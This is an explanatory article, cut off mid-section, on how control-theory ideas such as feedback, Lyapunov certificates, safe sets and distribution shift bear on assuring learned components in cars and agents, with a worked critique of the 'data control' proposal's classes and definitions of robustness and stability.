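# Control theory and the safety assurance of learned systems

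## What does a control engineer mean by a safe system, and why is a learned one harder to assure?

Control theory is the study of how to make a system behave as wanted by measuring what it does and adjusting its inputs. It grew up around machines such as steam engines, telephone amplifiers and aircraft. Engineers rarely have an exact description of the system they control, and much of the theory concerns what they can still guarantee without one. Cars, aircraft and robots now contain learned components, whose behaviour is fitted to data instead of written down as rules or equations, and somebody has to justify trusting them. Control theory is a natural place to look for help. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) proposed a general discipline, "data control", for analysing AI systems much as control engineers analyse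 machines. Whether that proposal or a more modest use of control theory can work depends on what the theory's guarantees rest on.

### The parts of a loop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. A neural network estimates the distance to the obstacle from camera images, and a second learned component, the planner, sets how hard the car brakes. The figures are illustrative, and many of the arguments that follow use the same car.

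Control engineers call the thing they want to control the plant, which here is the car on its road. The plant's state is the set of quantities that, together with the future inputs, determine how it will evolve. For the braking car, distance and speed are enough, regardless of how it reached them. The input is the brake command. A disturbance is any influence that the controller does not choose, such as a downhill slope or a patch of wet leaves. The controller is the rule that turns measurements into inputs, usually called a "policy" in machine learning.

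Sensors seldom measure the whole state, so engineers add an observer, which estimates the rest. The textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) gives the example of a car whose sensor measures only its sideways deviation from a path. The observer runs a model of the car alongside the real one and corrects the model whenever the predicted and measured deviations differ. This also lets it estimate the turning rate, and in the book's simulation the estimation error dies out within about three car lengths. The camera network in the braking car similarly supplies the estimate that the planner acts on, but engineers did not build a model of the car into it.

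A system can use its measurements once or continually. The lecture slides *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) describe open-loop control as "make a plan and execute it". An open-loop car would compute a whole sequence of brake commands when it first detected the obstacle, then carry it out regardless of what happened next. In a closed loop, or feedback loop, the car measures the distance again many times a second and uses each measurement to help set the next command.

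### Why feedback tolerates a wrong model

One line of arithmetic shows what the repeated measurement buys. Let x(t) be how far some quantity is from its desired value at step t, and suppose

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + b·u(t).

With no input u, the deviation grows by 20% a step. The number b is the strength with which the input acts, and the engineer believes that b = 1. She chooses the feedback rule u(t) = −0.9x(t). Putting the rule into the equation gives

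x(t+1) = (1.2 − 0.9b)·x(t),

so each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − 0.9b. It dies away whenever that multiplier lies strictly between −1 and 1, which happens for every b between about 0.22 and 2.44.

| True value of b | Multiplier per step | Deviation after ten steps, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 12.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 4.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.00006 |
| 2.0 | −0.60 | 0.06 |
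| 2.5 | −1.05 | 16.3 |

The engineer's estimate of b can be off by a factor of two in one direction or four in the other, and the deviation still shrinks to zero. At b = 0.2, the deviation grows by 2% per step, so the guarantee no longer holds.

If she plans in open loop instead, she works out all the inputs in advance from her model. The model has b = 1, but the true b is 0.8. From a starting deviation of 10, the first step brings it down to 4.8, where she expected 3. Nothing corrects the difference, and the plant multiplies it by 1.2 at every later step. After twenty steps the deviation is about 77. With feedback and the same wrong model, it would be practically zero.

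Real plants behave in a similar way. Åström and Murray simulate a cruise controller raising a car's speed from 25 to 30 metres per second, with the car's mass anywhere from 1,000 to 3,000 kg. The car reaches the new speed in about five seconds in every case. They also calculate how large the relative error in a model of such a car can be before the loop could become unstable. At the frequency where the loop is most sensitive, the limit is 87%.

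### Stability, robustness and safety

In the scalar example, the multiplier alone shows whether the system is stable. Most systems can't be checked so directly, so engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else near it, and never increases as the system evolves. If such a V exists, a system that starts near the desired state stays near it. If V strictly decreases at every step, the system also returns to that state. A frictionless pendulum that starts near the bottom of its swing stays near it but never settles there, because its total energy is constant.

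For the scalar loop, V = x² works. Each step multiplies V by (1.2 − 0.9b)², which is below 1 for exactly the values of b found above. V therefore proves stability for a whole family of plants, so we don't need to know which of them is the real one. V is an example of a certificate, a mathematical object whose properties, once checked, prove a claim about a system. Checking this certificate takes one line of algebra, but finding one for a complicated plant can be very hard.

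Robustness is the range of conditions over which a property holds, so a claim of robustness has to specify both the property and the conditions. Suppose a disturbance of up to 0.1 acts on the scalar system at each step, and the deviation must never exceed 1. With multiplier m, the worst disturbances drive the deviation towards 0.1/(1 − |m|). Keeping it within 1 requires b to lie between 0.33 and 2.33, a narrower range than stability requires. At b = 0.3 the loop is stable, but a constant disturbance of 0.1 drives the deviation towards 1.43. Stability in the control engineer's sense requires only that bounded disturbances produce bounded errors, and the bound may be too large for the purpose.

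*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a system can meet every constraint at one moment and still be unsafe, because a later violation may already be unavoidable. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, ten metres from an obstacle, will hit it even under full braking, because stopping takes about 33 metres. Engineers therefore work with the safe set, which contains the states from which the available actions can keep the system out of failure forever. In this tradition, calling a system safe means claiming that it starts in such a set and that its controller keeps it there under every disturbance within stated limits.

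Feedback corrects for errors in the model of the plant, but it responds to measurement errors as if they were real deviations, which matters a great deal for learned perception. If the controller in the scalar example receives x + e instead of x, with b = 1 and a constant error e, the deviation settles at about −1.29e and stays there. Åström and Murray list sensor noise among the drawbacks of feedback, along with the danger that a badly designed loop creates instability. Their remedy for noise is careful filtering, which assumes the engineer knows roughly what the noise looks like.

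### What a learned component changes

Learning from data does not by itself make a system hard to assure. An engineer unsure of b can apply some known inputs, record the response and conclude that b lies between 0.9 and 1.1. That whole interval is inside the stable range, so the system is stable whatever the exact value of b. Schoellig and colleagues point out that control engineers have long used data to identify models and to adapt controllers during operation. In such cases the engineer often already knows the form of the equation and uses the data to estimate a few numbers.

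A network that finds obstacles in images is harder to assure because nobody can write out the correct relation between pixels and obstacles against which to check the network. Ullrich and colleagues describe the change as a move from mathematically explicit systems, such as differential equations, to implicit ones based on data. The network is still explicit in one sense, since anyone with its weights can write out the function it computes.

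Large inputs make a learned system even harder to check. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels consists of about 6.2 million numbers. An engineer can check a two-number state on a grid of 100 by 100 points, which is 10,000 cases, but a similar grid over all possible images would have far too many points to check. Most of those images would be meaningless static, and no formula picks out the ones a camera could record on a road.

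The requirements for a learned system are also less precise. Ordinary software has a specification that states exactly what it must and must not do and under which conditions, and a reviewer can trace a line of code back to it. For the network, the developers have a collection of labelled images, and the requirement is in effect to label new images in the same way. What that means in heavy rain, or for a mattress lying on the road, depends on what the training happened to produce.

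Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, set out how this blocks the standard analysis. Their simulated car follows another vehicle, using one network to detect vehicles and another to find the lane. They write the closed loop as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e))),

where h is the perception, g the controller, f the motion of the car and e the environment, including weather and light. With h set aside, the rest is a classical control system. If h came with reasonable error bounds, they observe, the usual tools for proving stability and safety would become available. It comes with none, and its errors vary with e in complicated ways. In one of their rainy and foggy scenes the network fails to detect a vehicle at all.

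When a model is inexact, engineers commonly treat its error as another disturbance of bounded size, and prove that the state ends up within a distance of its target that depends on the bound. This approach can fail when a camera misses a vehicle, because the smallest valid bound on the error may be as large as the distance to that vehicle, and a proof with that bound is useless to the driver. Some learned models do have usable error bounds. Schoellig and colleagues review several for learned models of a plant's motion, but those bounds depend on assumptions about the noise and the kind of function to be learned, and at least one method becomes overconfident when the engineer has picked the wrong kind.

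### Distribution shift

In statistical terms, the network should learn the input-output relation P(Y|X), the probability of each output Y given the input X. In the car, X is the image and Y is whether an obstacle is present. The data-generating process here includes roads, weather, traffic and the camera. Classical learning methods assume that training examples and later ones are drawn independently from a single distribution. Ullrich and colleagues note that physical systems violate this assumption for ordinary reasons, such as sensor noise, production tolerances or recalibration, and that even minor changes in the data can significantly affect performance.

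Any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift. The kinds of shift differ in what they do to P(Y|X):

- In covariate shift the inputs change and the relation stays as it was. Suppose a model predicts deceleration from brake pressure, and the car moves to a city where drivers brake harder. The physics is the same. Ullrich and colleagues regard this case as manageable when the input causes the output, though a model that met few hard stops in training may still have fitted them badly.
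- In concept shift the relation itself changes over time. The brake pads wear, and the same pressure produces less deceleration.
- In target shift the outputs become more or less common, while each output still produces the same kinds of input.

Target shift is the least intuitive. It affects perception because an obstacle causes its image, and the network has to infer the cause from the effect. Suppose a certain dark shape appears in 90% of images with an obstacle and in 5% of images without one. If half the training images contain obstacles, an image with the shape has about a 95% chance of containing one. On a road where one image in a hundred contains an obstacle, that chance falls to about 15%. A network that learned the 95% figure will brake for shadows there, even though the camera and the obstacles haven't changed.

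A common measure of the size of a shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q it is the average, over data drawn from P, of log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and in general its value changes if P and Q trade places, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same variance σ², it has a simple form:

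KL = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²).

If the average brightness of training images has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, and that of dusk images has a mean of 80 and the same standard deviation, the divergence is 1,600/800 = 2. If the dusk mean were 100, the divergence would be 0.5. The formula includes nothing about the network, so we need separate evidence of whether the network still finds the obstacle at dusk.

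### Verification and assurance

Verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive analysis, that a component or a model of a system meets its specification. Assurance is the full argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose someone proves, for 10,000 test images, that changing every pixel by up to 1% never alters a neural network's answer. This proof may be useful, but it doesn't show whether those answers were right, what happens in fog, or whether the network reports an obstacle early enough for a car to stop.

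Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that even formally verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when someone connects them to the requirements of the system around it. They also argue that good benchmark scores do not establish that the complete system will behave correctly or fail safely when conditions shift. To make the connection for the braking car, an engineer would start from the requirement to stop in time, derive the distance at which perception must report the obstacle, and then ask how often it may fail to do so and in what weather.

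Classical control has this gap too. The Lyapunov function for the scalar loop verifies a claim about an equation, for b between 0.22 and 2.44, but someone still has to measure the real brakes. That is a modest task when there is only one number to measure, but for a camera network it is most of the work of assurance. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes an approach that frames the link as a contract, under which the learned component must reach a stated level of performance as long as its inputs satisfy stated assumptions. The *MLEAP Final Report* from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses "learning assurance" for a process that adapts the established principles of development assurance to learned components and runs alongside the safety assessment of the whole system.

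## What is data control, and how does it classify AI systems?

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explained why developers cannot assure the safety of a car that uses neural networks just by thoroughly checking each component before assembly. Developers often take a network that can already process images in general and fine-tune it, or train it further on their own task. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a proof about the original network no longer applies to the finished one. The survey concluded that assurance has to use data from the task and from operation, and that assurance methods should be general enough to apply to future architectures. It also questioned whether a general formal proof was a sensible goal for systems this complex.

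Lars Ullrich, lead author of the earlier work, introduced data control in 2025 with a largely new group of colleagues. It uses ideas from control theory to provide the missing generality.

### Data-driven control, turned round

In data-driven control, engineers use recorded data, and increasingly machine learning, to model a plant or design its controller. Estimating the input strength b in the scalar example from a few test inputs is a simple case. Ullrich and colleagues describe data control as the inverse, in which the control engineer's way of analysing systems is applied to AI. For the braking car, a researcher in data-driven control might try to learn a better braking rule from recorded stops, while one in data control would ask what class of system the camera network belongs to and which properties it must have.

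The proposal is "top-down" because it starts with general definitions and refines them later. Control engineers define stability once, for systems in general, and then work out what it means for particular kinds of system. Ullrich and colleagues want to do the same for any system that learns from data and has inputs and outputs. They contrast this with existing safety research, in which researchers prove something about one architecture or application and have to start again with the next. They exclude rule-based AI because they consider it easier to manage.

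A definition that fits every system may not support any particular conclusion about any of them. The general definitions in control theory are useful because specific tests follow from them. For example, the scalar loop is stable exactly when 1.2 − 0.9b lies between −1 and 1. Data control would need comparable tests for each class of AI system, which the proposal leaves to later work.

### Cause and effect in the data

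Ullrich and colleagues first distinguish predictions by the direction of causation. They call a prediction causal if it goes from cause to effect, such as predicting deceleration from brake pressure, and anticausal if it goes from effect to cause, such as identifying an obstacle from an image.

The difference matters because of a principle from causal inference: the way a cause produces its effect does not change merely because the cause becomes more or less common. In the causal case, P(Y|X) is that mechanism, so it survives covariate shift. In the anticausal case the mechanism is P(X|Y), and the network needs the reverse. By Bayes' rule,

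P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)·P(Y) / P(X),

so the right answer depends on P(Y), the frequency of obstacles, as in the example of the dark shape. An engineer who knows the direction of causation can say in advance which changes will make the learned relation wrong.

Causal models can also represent interventions, which are deliberate changes to the process that produces the data. Ullrich and colleagues use the example of a traffic light in a system that predicts how other cars will move. A purely statistical model learns one relation from the traffic in its training data, while a causal model gives separate distributions for red and green. A self-driving car also has to deal with images, with quantities that are hard to observe, such as tyre friction, and with human behaviour, which has no purely physical mechanism. Ullrich and colleagues concede that causal methods struggle with all three.

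### One process, three kinds of model

Ullrich and colleagues next claim that differential equations, causal models and statistical models all describe the same data-generating process in different amounts of detail. They illustrate this with the Lotka–Volterra equations for X₁ prey and X₂ predators:

dX₁/dt = X₁(ε₁ − γ₁X₂)

dX₂/dt = −X₂(ε₂ − γ₂X₁)

Here ε₁ is the rate at which prey reproduce, γ₁ is the rate at which predators eat them, ε₂ is the predators' death rate, and γ₂ is the rate at which eating prey lets predators reproduce. A causal graph of the same system has only arrows showing that each population affects the growth of both. A recurrent neural network trained on past population counts can predict the next ones without anyone specifying equations or arrows.

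A numerical example shows how the descriptions differ. Suppose there are 100 prey and 50 predators, with ε₂ = 0.4 and γ₂ = 0.005. The predators then increase at a rate of −50 × (0.4 − 0.005 × 100) = 5 per unit of time. If a disease raises their death rate ε₂ to 0.6, they decrease at the same rate. The arrows remain correct and the equations need only a new value for ε₂, but a network trained before the disease will still predict growth. If a second species of predator arrives, the arrows have to change too.

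Ullrich and colleagues turn this picture into three formal statements. One of them, the "common structural knowledge corollary", is that the structure in a causal model is part of the structure in the differential equation. This is plausible when the causal model is right, because anyone can read the arrows off the equations. But a causal model learned from data may have the wrong arrows, and the statement includes no condition to exclude this. It is also not a corollary in the usual sense, since it follows from no theorem and Ullrich and colleagues write that they "postulate" it.

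The "common alignment postulate" concerns parameters. It holds that the parameters of a statistical model, such as a network's weights, contain the meaning of the equation's parameters and more:

S_stat(𝒫_stat) ⊇ S_ODE(𝒫_ODE).

𝒫 stands for each model's parameters, and the operators S translate them into a shared "meaning space". Ullrich and colleagues do not construct these operators, so nobody can yet check the postulate for a given network. They support it with an analogy. When someone fits a stiffer spring to a machine, an engineer updates their model by measuring the new stiffness, and a machine-learning developer updates theirs by fine-tuning the network on new data.

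The postulate is too strong as a general statement. With the original numbers above, populations of 80 prey and 50 predators stay constant, and they still do if all four parameters double. A network trained only on records of this balance could predict it perfectly, but its weights could not contain the four parameters, because the data don't determine them. The postulate therefore needs a condition on how informative the data are. Control engineers face the same problem when they identify a plant, so they apply varied test inputs instead of just recording it in a steady state.

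The "principle of statistical dynamics" is the most important of the three for what follows. It holds that the relation between inputs and outputs can itself change over time:

dP(Y|X)/dt = F(𝒳, CAU, LV, CF, I, CTX, TSK, E, t).

The arguments of F are the observable inputs 𝒳, causal relations CAU, latent (unobserved) variables LV, confounders CF (which influence several variables at once), interventions I, context CTX, task conditions TSK, the environment E and time t. In the example, a second predator species changes CAU, a cull by hunters is an intervention, and the season belongs to the context.

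Ullrich and colleagues give no form for F, so the formula can't predict how fast a relation will change. They also acknowledge that F's arguments overlap. The formula can still serve as a checklist, and they recommend it for documenting the assumptions behind a choice of architecture, inputs and outputs. Whether the relation changes also depends on what the engineer measures. In the same car, the relation between brake pressure and deceleration drifts as the pads wear, but a relation that also includes pad thickness may not.

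### Interventions in place of control inputs

Ullrich and colleagues pair control inputs U with interventions I (U ≡ I). A control input is a deliberate action that changes the plant's state, and an intervention is a deliberate manipulation that changes the statistical relation. They considered pairing interventions with disturbances instead, because an AI system usually cannot choose the interventions it meets. They decided against it because a system should withstand disturbances, whereas an intervention such as a red light should change its predictions. Their scheme does count unknown interventions, latent variables and confounders as disturbances.

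The pairing leaves out the fact that control inputs are useful because the engineer can choose them. In the scalar loop, the deviation shrank because the engineer was free to set u = −0.9x. The car company does not set the traffic lights, so a theorem about choosing U well gives no guarantee about I. In classical control, a red light fits better as a measured disturbance, which the controller can sense and respond to but cannot choose.

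The authors recognise that controllers exist to influence a process, while AI systems mostly have to accept their surroundings as they are. They link the name "data control" to permanent review and monitoring, which brings it closer to quality control than to feedback. Some learned components do choose control inputs, however. The planner in the braking car is a controller, and ordinary control theory applies to it directly.

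### The three classes

The classification itself concerns how the relation between a model's inputs and outputs may change while the model is in use. In a static system it never changes:

P(Y|X)ₜ₊₁ = P(Y|X)ₜ for all t.

Ullrich and colleagues give the object detectors YOLO and Fast R-CNN as examples. Such a detector always gives the same output for a given image, whatever it has processed before. An engineer can therefore test it on inputs in any order, and a runtime monitor can flag a change in its input-output relation as a sign of trouble.

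A non-stationary system has no memory either, but its current input can change the relation:

P(Y|X)ₜ = f_ns(Xₜ).

One example is the conditional neural process, a network that receives a small set of solved examples with each new question. Suppose one predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed and data on its last ten stops. It should predict a longer distance if those stops were on a wet road than if they were on a dry one. An engineer can still test the network one input at a time, but has to vary the examples as well as the speed. A monitor for this class cannot treat every change in the relation as a fault, because the system is meant to adapt.

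A dynamic system has an internal memory h that its inputs keep updating:

P(Y|X)ₜ₊₁ = f_dyn(P(Y|X)ₜ, hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, Xₜ).

Dynamic systems include recurrent networks and reinforcement-learning systems that keep revising their value estimates in operation. Recorded data counts as memory only if the system uses it to adapt. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, a tracker with memory may correctly report a hazard for an image that shows no pedestrian. Tests of such a system therefore have to cover histories as well as single inputs. If ten kinds of input matter, ten tests cover a static system, but covering every sequence of five inputs to a dynamic system takes 100,000. Ullrich and colleagues therefore hold that nobody can analyse a dynamic system without considering its previous use.

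### Problems in the definitions

The definition of a static system contains a mathematical slip. It describes the relation as the same at every step, but then gives dP(Y|X)/dt as constant when it should be zero. Suppose a detector gives a certain image a 90% chance of containing an obstacle, and that figure falls by one percentage point every week. The derivative is constant, but after ten weeks the figure is 80%. This fall can't continue forever, because a probability can't go below zero, but it could easily last long enough to cause an accident.

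The equation for dynamic systems has a timing problem. If a pedestrian appears in the image at step t, the tracker stores this in hₜ₊₁, which should influence how it treats the next image. But the formula for the next relation uses hₜ, which was computed before the pedestrian appeared. The problem does not show when Ullrich and colleagues check their definition, because they use a recurrent network that takes its own prediction as its next input and so receives no new information from outside. For a network that receives camera images, hₜ₊₁ must replace hₜ in the formula.

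A more serious difficulty is that P(Y|X) stands for two different relations. In the principle of statistical dynamics, it is the relation in the world that a model should learn, but in the class definitions it is the relation that the model implements. When brake pads wear, the relation in the world changes while a static model stays the same, and the danger comes from this mismatch. Classifying the model as static establishes only that it will not change. Showing whether it should change requires separate evidence about the brakes.

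The line between static and non-stationary systems is also hard to draw. Ullrich and colleagues classify the object detector YOLO as static and another detector, DETR, as non-stationary because DETR uses a transformer. A transformer is a type of network built around attention, an operation that weighs the parts of an input against one another. But with fixed weights, both detectors are fixed functions from images to labelled boxes, and neither retains anything from one image to the next, so both are static by the equation for static systems. The distinction makes sense only once the input is divided into a question and its context, as in the stopping-distance example, where the relation between speed and distance depends on the ten previous stops. The definition does not specify how to divide a photograph this way.

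### Memory and the boundary of the system

Transformers, which most of today's language models and agents contain, raise a further problem. Ullrich and colleagues class ordinary transformers as memoryless, arguing that attention depends only on the current input and that earlier use leaves no trace. This is correct for a single pass through a transformer with fixed weights, but people rarely run a language model for only one pass.

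*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes generative models as nested dynamical systems that evolve along four axes: positions in the input sequence, layers of the network, generation steps, and exchanges with the outside world. At each generation step, the model's latest output becomes part of its next input. Over a conversation, the replies of both sides accumulate in the context. In the paper's example, a user asks for a flight, the model asks what time of day would suit, and the user gives a short reply that the model can use only if it has kept the original request.

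An agent that keeps notes is also a dynamic system. Let F be a transformer with fixed weights, Xₜ a new observation and hₜ a file of notes. At each step the agent computes its output from F(Xₜ, hₜ) and adds part of that output to the file as a new line, which gives hₜ₊₁. The notes therefore follow an equation of the form hₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, Xₜ), as the definition of a dynamic system requires. The transformer on its own has no memory, so the classification depends on whether the analyst counts the notes as part of the system.

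| Boundary drawn around | Input | Memory inside the boundary | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the transformer | All the text so far | None | Non-stationary |
| One conversation | The latest message | The conversation so far | Dynamic |
| An agent with a notes file | The latest message or observation | Conversation and notes | Dynamic, across conversations |

The choice of boundary affects safety because it determines what engineers test. An engineer who tests only the transformer will submit separate inputs and check each output. Those tests could all pass while the agent still misjudges the braking distance because of a mistaken note from the week before.

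Data control could keep its classes by requiring analysts to choose a system's boundary before they identify its state, as control engineers already must. Ullrich and colleagues warn that a method's name does not determine its class, and they classify as dynamic one relative of the transformer that can write to its own memory. They advise examining the specific architecture, but that isn't enough for the agent, because its notes are outside the network.

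Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, draw a wider boundary. They study AI agents inside control loops. They include an agent's memory in the state of the whole loop and give it its own equation, but treat retrieved documents as external input. On this view, a manual maintained by somebody else is an input, while notes the agent writes for itself are memory, even if both are files on the same disk.

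Their classification is also finer at the upper end. It has five levels, according to what an agent can change during operation:

- nothing, which gives a fixed system;
- its own parameters and memory, which gives a time-varying one;
- the choice among ready-made controllers or tools, which gives a switched system;
- the way the components connect, which gives a hybrid system, in which smooth motion and sudden jumps mix;
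- its goals and the design of the controller, which gives a hybrid system whose design itself evolves.

Data control classifies both an agent that keeps notes and an agent that rewrites its own goals as dynamic, although the second is much harder to assure. Control theorists already have methods for proving stability under slow adaptation, switching and jumps, at least when each occurs alone.

### What data control requires, and who has taken it up

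Data control requires observable inputs and outputs, and a detailed specification of what the system should do and in what environment. Ullrich and colleagues do not require access to the system's internals, which would help a car maker that buys a sealed component from a supplier. But the component's class depends on whether it has a memory, and observing it from outside can't rule out a memory. A component might behave the same way for a million inputs and then change because an internal counter has reached its limit, so the supplier would have to disclose at least whether the component stores anything.

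The specification is harder to provide, especially for perception. Ullrich and colleagues see requiring one as an advantage, since it would force developers to write down assumptions that are now implicit in their datasets. That would be useful even if the rest of the proposal failed. But the specification would still be difficult to write, and the proposal's definitions of robustness, sensitivity and stability depend on having one.

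Ullrich and colleagues published the proposal in the *IEEE Open Journal of Intelligent Transportation Systems* and included no experiment. They use examples from automated driving to show where the definitions might apply. They also sketch ways to check a model's inputs and behaviour during operation, but leave implementing and evaluating them to future research.

Little work on data control has followed so far. The closest to an application is a simulation study by Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025), *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, in which a planner accounts for how reliable recent predictions of other vehicles' movements have been. The study reports improved safety, but it does not test the three classes, and it predates the data control article, which lists it among "initial efforts". The lead author's publication list on the FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg page *Dr.-Ing.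 Lars Ullrich* runs to 2025 and contains no further paper on the subject.

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026), a later paper led by the data control proposal's lead author, briefly cites data control as a complementary perspective and adds that many questions about AI safety remain open. It also outlines a driving system in which attention connects the modules and a shared record of the situation is continually updated. Such a system would be dynamic under data control's definitions even if every transformer in it were memoryless, so the choice of system boundary matters in practice for Ullrich's own work. Independent applications or critiques of data control are hard to find, so its usefulness to engineers outside the original group is untested.

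Other researchers are bringing control theory to AI in different ways. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal optimal control, the mathematics of choosing the best inputs over time, should be central to research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Amo Alonso and Pavone propose feedback controllers that measure and correct a generative model's internal states as it runs. Because these controllers choose the corrections, they have a control input in the ordinary sense, which data control's interventions do not provide.

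## Do data control's definitions of robustness, sensitivity and stability work?

Ullrich and colleagues sort AI systems into classes, then define three properties for engineers to specify and check. A robust system behaves the same when certain circumstances change, a sensitive one changes its behaviour by a suitable amount when other circumstances change, and a stable one settles after a disturbance. All three definitions are formulas about P(Y|X). The calculations below, which are not in the proposal, apply these formulas to cases simple enough that the right verdict is obvious.

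Each formula gets some of these cases wrong, mainly because it compares a system only with itself in other circumstances or a moment earlier, not with what the system should do.

### Robustness

The engineer lists the factors that should make no difference and gives a range for each. The system is robust if

P_γ₁(Y|X) = P_γ₂(Y|X)

for any two circumstances γ₁ and γ₂ within those ranges. For an object detector, Ullrich and colleagues suggest sensor noise, sensor drift and adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to mislead the network. Another of their examples is the angle at which a camera sits on the car. They conclude that the performance of a robust system will remain as specified.

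The formula needs interpretation before it can be used. If X is the image that reaches the network, every detector with fixed weights and no memory is robust, because it gives the same output for the same image in any weather. Fog affects the output only by changing the image. The condition is informative only if X is the scene in front of the car, such as a pedestrian 40 metres away, and the circumstances include everything between the scene and the network.

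On that reading, exact equality is too strict. Suppose the network's estimate of the distance to the pedestrian is Gaussian with a mean of 40 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a slight tilt of the camera moves the mean by 20 centimetres. The two distributions differ, so the network fails the definition, although the difference wouldn't matter to a driver. The natural fix is to allow a small KL divergence, which in this case is 0.04/8 = 0.005 by the Gaussian formula.

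The tolerance should apply to the divergence from one reference circumstance. A tilt the other way also gives a divergence of 0.005 from the level camera, but the two tilted cameras are 40 centimetres apart and diverge by 0.16/8 = 0.02. Checking each tilt against the level camera therefore does not show that every pair is within 0.005.

A single number for the tolerance is also hard to choose, because KL divergence takes no account of consequences. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian with probability 0.999 in clear weather and 0.99 in mist, so that it misses ten times as many. The divergence of the clear-weather distribution from the misty one is

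0.999·ln(0.999/0.99) + 0.001·ln(0.001/0.01) ≈ 0.0067.

A 23-centimetre shift in the distance estimate above has about the same divergence, so a tolerance that allows this harmless shift would also allow the tenfold rise in missed pedestrians.

Robustness also does not show that the system works. A detector that never reports a pedestrian behaves identically in sun, rain and fog, so it counts as perfectly robust. Showing that a detector works requires separate evidence that it performs well in at least one circumstance, and even that may not be enough. Suppose a detector misses 1% of adults and 5% of children in all circumstances. It misses 1.4% of pedestrians where a tenth of them are children, and 3% outside a school where half are children. P(Y|X) is the same in both places, but the error rate more than doubles because the mix of scenes is different.

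The condition can at least be restated as one that statisticians know how to test. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) treats a change in P(Y|X) over time as a dependence between Y and time once X is known. If we replace time with circumstances, a system is robust when knowing the circumstance does not help us predict its output for a given scene. Engineers could test this on recorded scenes, though finding no difference in a finite test would not prove that there is none.

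### The older meaning of stability

Researchers studying dataset shift had already used almost the same formula to define stability. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, call a distribution P(Y|Z) stable if it is the same in any two environments that share a causal graph. They discuss a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia using hospital records. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. Someone who used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home. If the records had included intensive care, a prediction that accounted for it would have held under any admission policy.

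To test whether a relation is stable under their definition, the analyst draws the causal graph and marks the arrows that may vary between environments. The relation is stable if the mechanism that produces Y does not vary and no active path from the inputs to Y contains a marked arrow. (An active path is one along which the variables still carry information about each other, given the information the model already has.) Data control's robustness needs no causal graph, which is an advantage for images, but it provides no way to establish the property other than trying out circumstances. Its stated ranges are a useful addition, because the older definition requires invariance to shifts of any size. Subbaswamy and colleagues found that stable models limit the worst case, but unstable ones can do better on average.

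A later paper measures stability by performance. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, divide the variables into a set Z whose distribution stays fixed, a set W whose distribution given Z may change, and the rest. They then look for the fraction q of the data on which the model does worst:

R_q = max over h of (1/q)·E[h(W,Z)·μ(W,Z)], subject to E[h(W,Z)|Z] = q.

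Here μ is the model's expected loss given W and Z, and h, which lies between 0 and 1, selects the cases. The constraint keeps the distribution of Z the same as in the full data.

For a pedestrian detector, Z could be the type of road and W the weather. Suppose that on every type of road, 80% of images are dry, 15% are rainy and 5% are foggy, and that the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in dry images, 6% in rainy ones and 20% in foggy ones. It misses 2.7% on average. The worst fifth of the images are the foggy and rainy ones, where it misses (5 × 20 + 15 × 6)/20 = 9.5%. A detector that never reports a pedestrian would have a miss rate of 100%, so it would fail this test, although it passes data control's.

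Subbaswamy and colleagues tried their method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They asked how the model would perform if doctors ordered a laboratory test more or less often while the patients stayed the same. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients in the data from one hospital, and for 23% at a second hospital in the same network with similar patients. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the worst case that the method had estimated from the first hospital's data alone, with q set to give a 23% ordering rate. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison. The method also cannot evaluate situations that never occur in the data, such as snow if none of the images contain it.

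Ullrich and colleagues know this work but chose different terms. They call invariance under shift "robustness" and reserve "stability" for systems with memory. In control engineering, they argue, stability applies only to systems that evolve over time, whereas the shift researchers also apply the word to static models. They expect increasingly autonomous systems to contain more internal memory, for which analysing invariance under shift is not enough. They also object that the earlier methods do not extend to high-dimensional inputs. Their choice of terms is sensible, because a network without memory has no internal state that could converge or diverge over time.

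### Sensitivity

A car that behaved the same in all circumstances would be dangerous. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* describes a street with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, just after lessons end. The road ahead is clear, but children may run out between the parked cars, so driving at the speed limit may be too fast. On a motorway, the car could safely use the same amount of free space.

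Data control's definition of sensitivity is meant to capture this. For each factor λ that should matter, the engineer chooses a threshold τ, a ratio α and a tolerance ε. Whenever two values of the factor differ by an amount δ greater than τ, the system must satisfy

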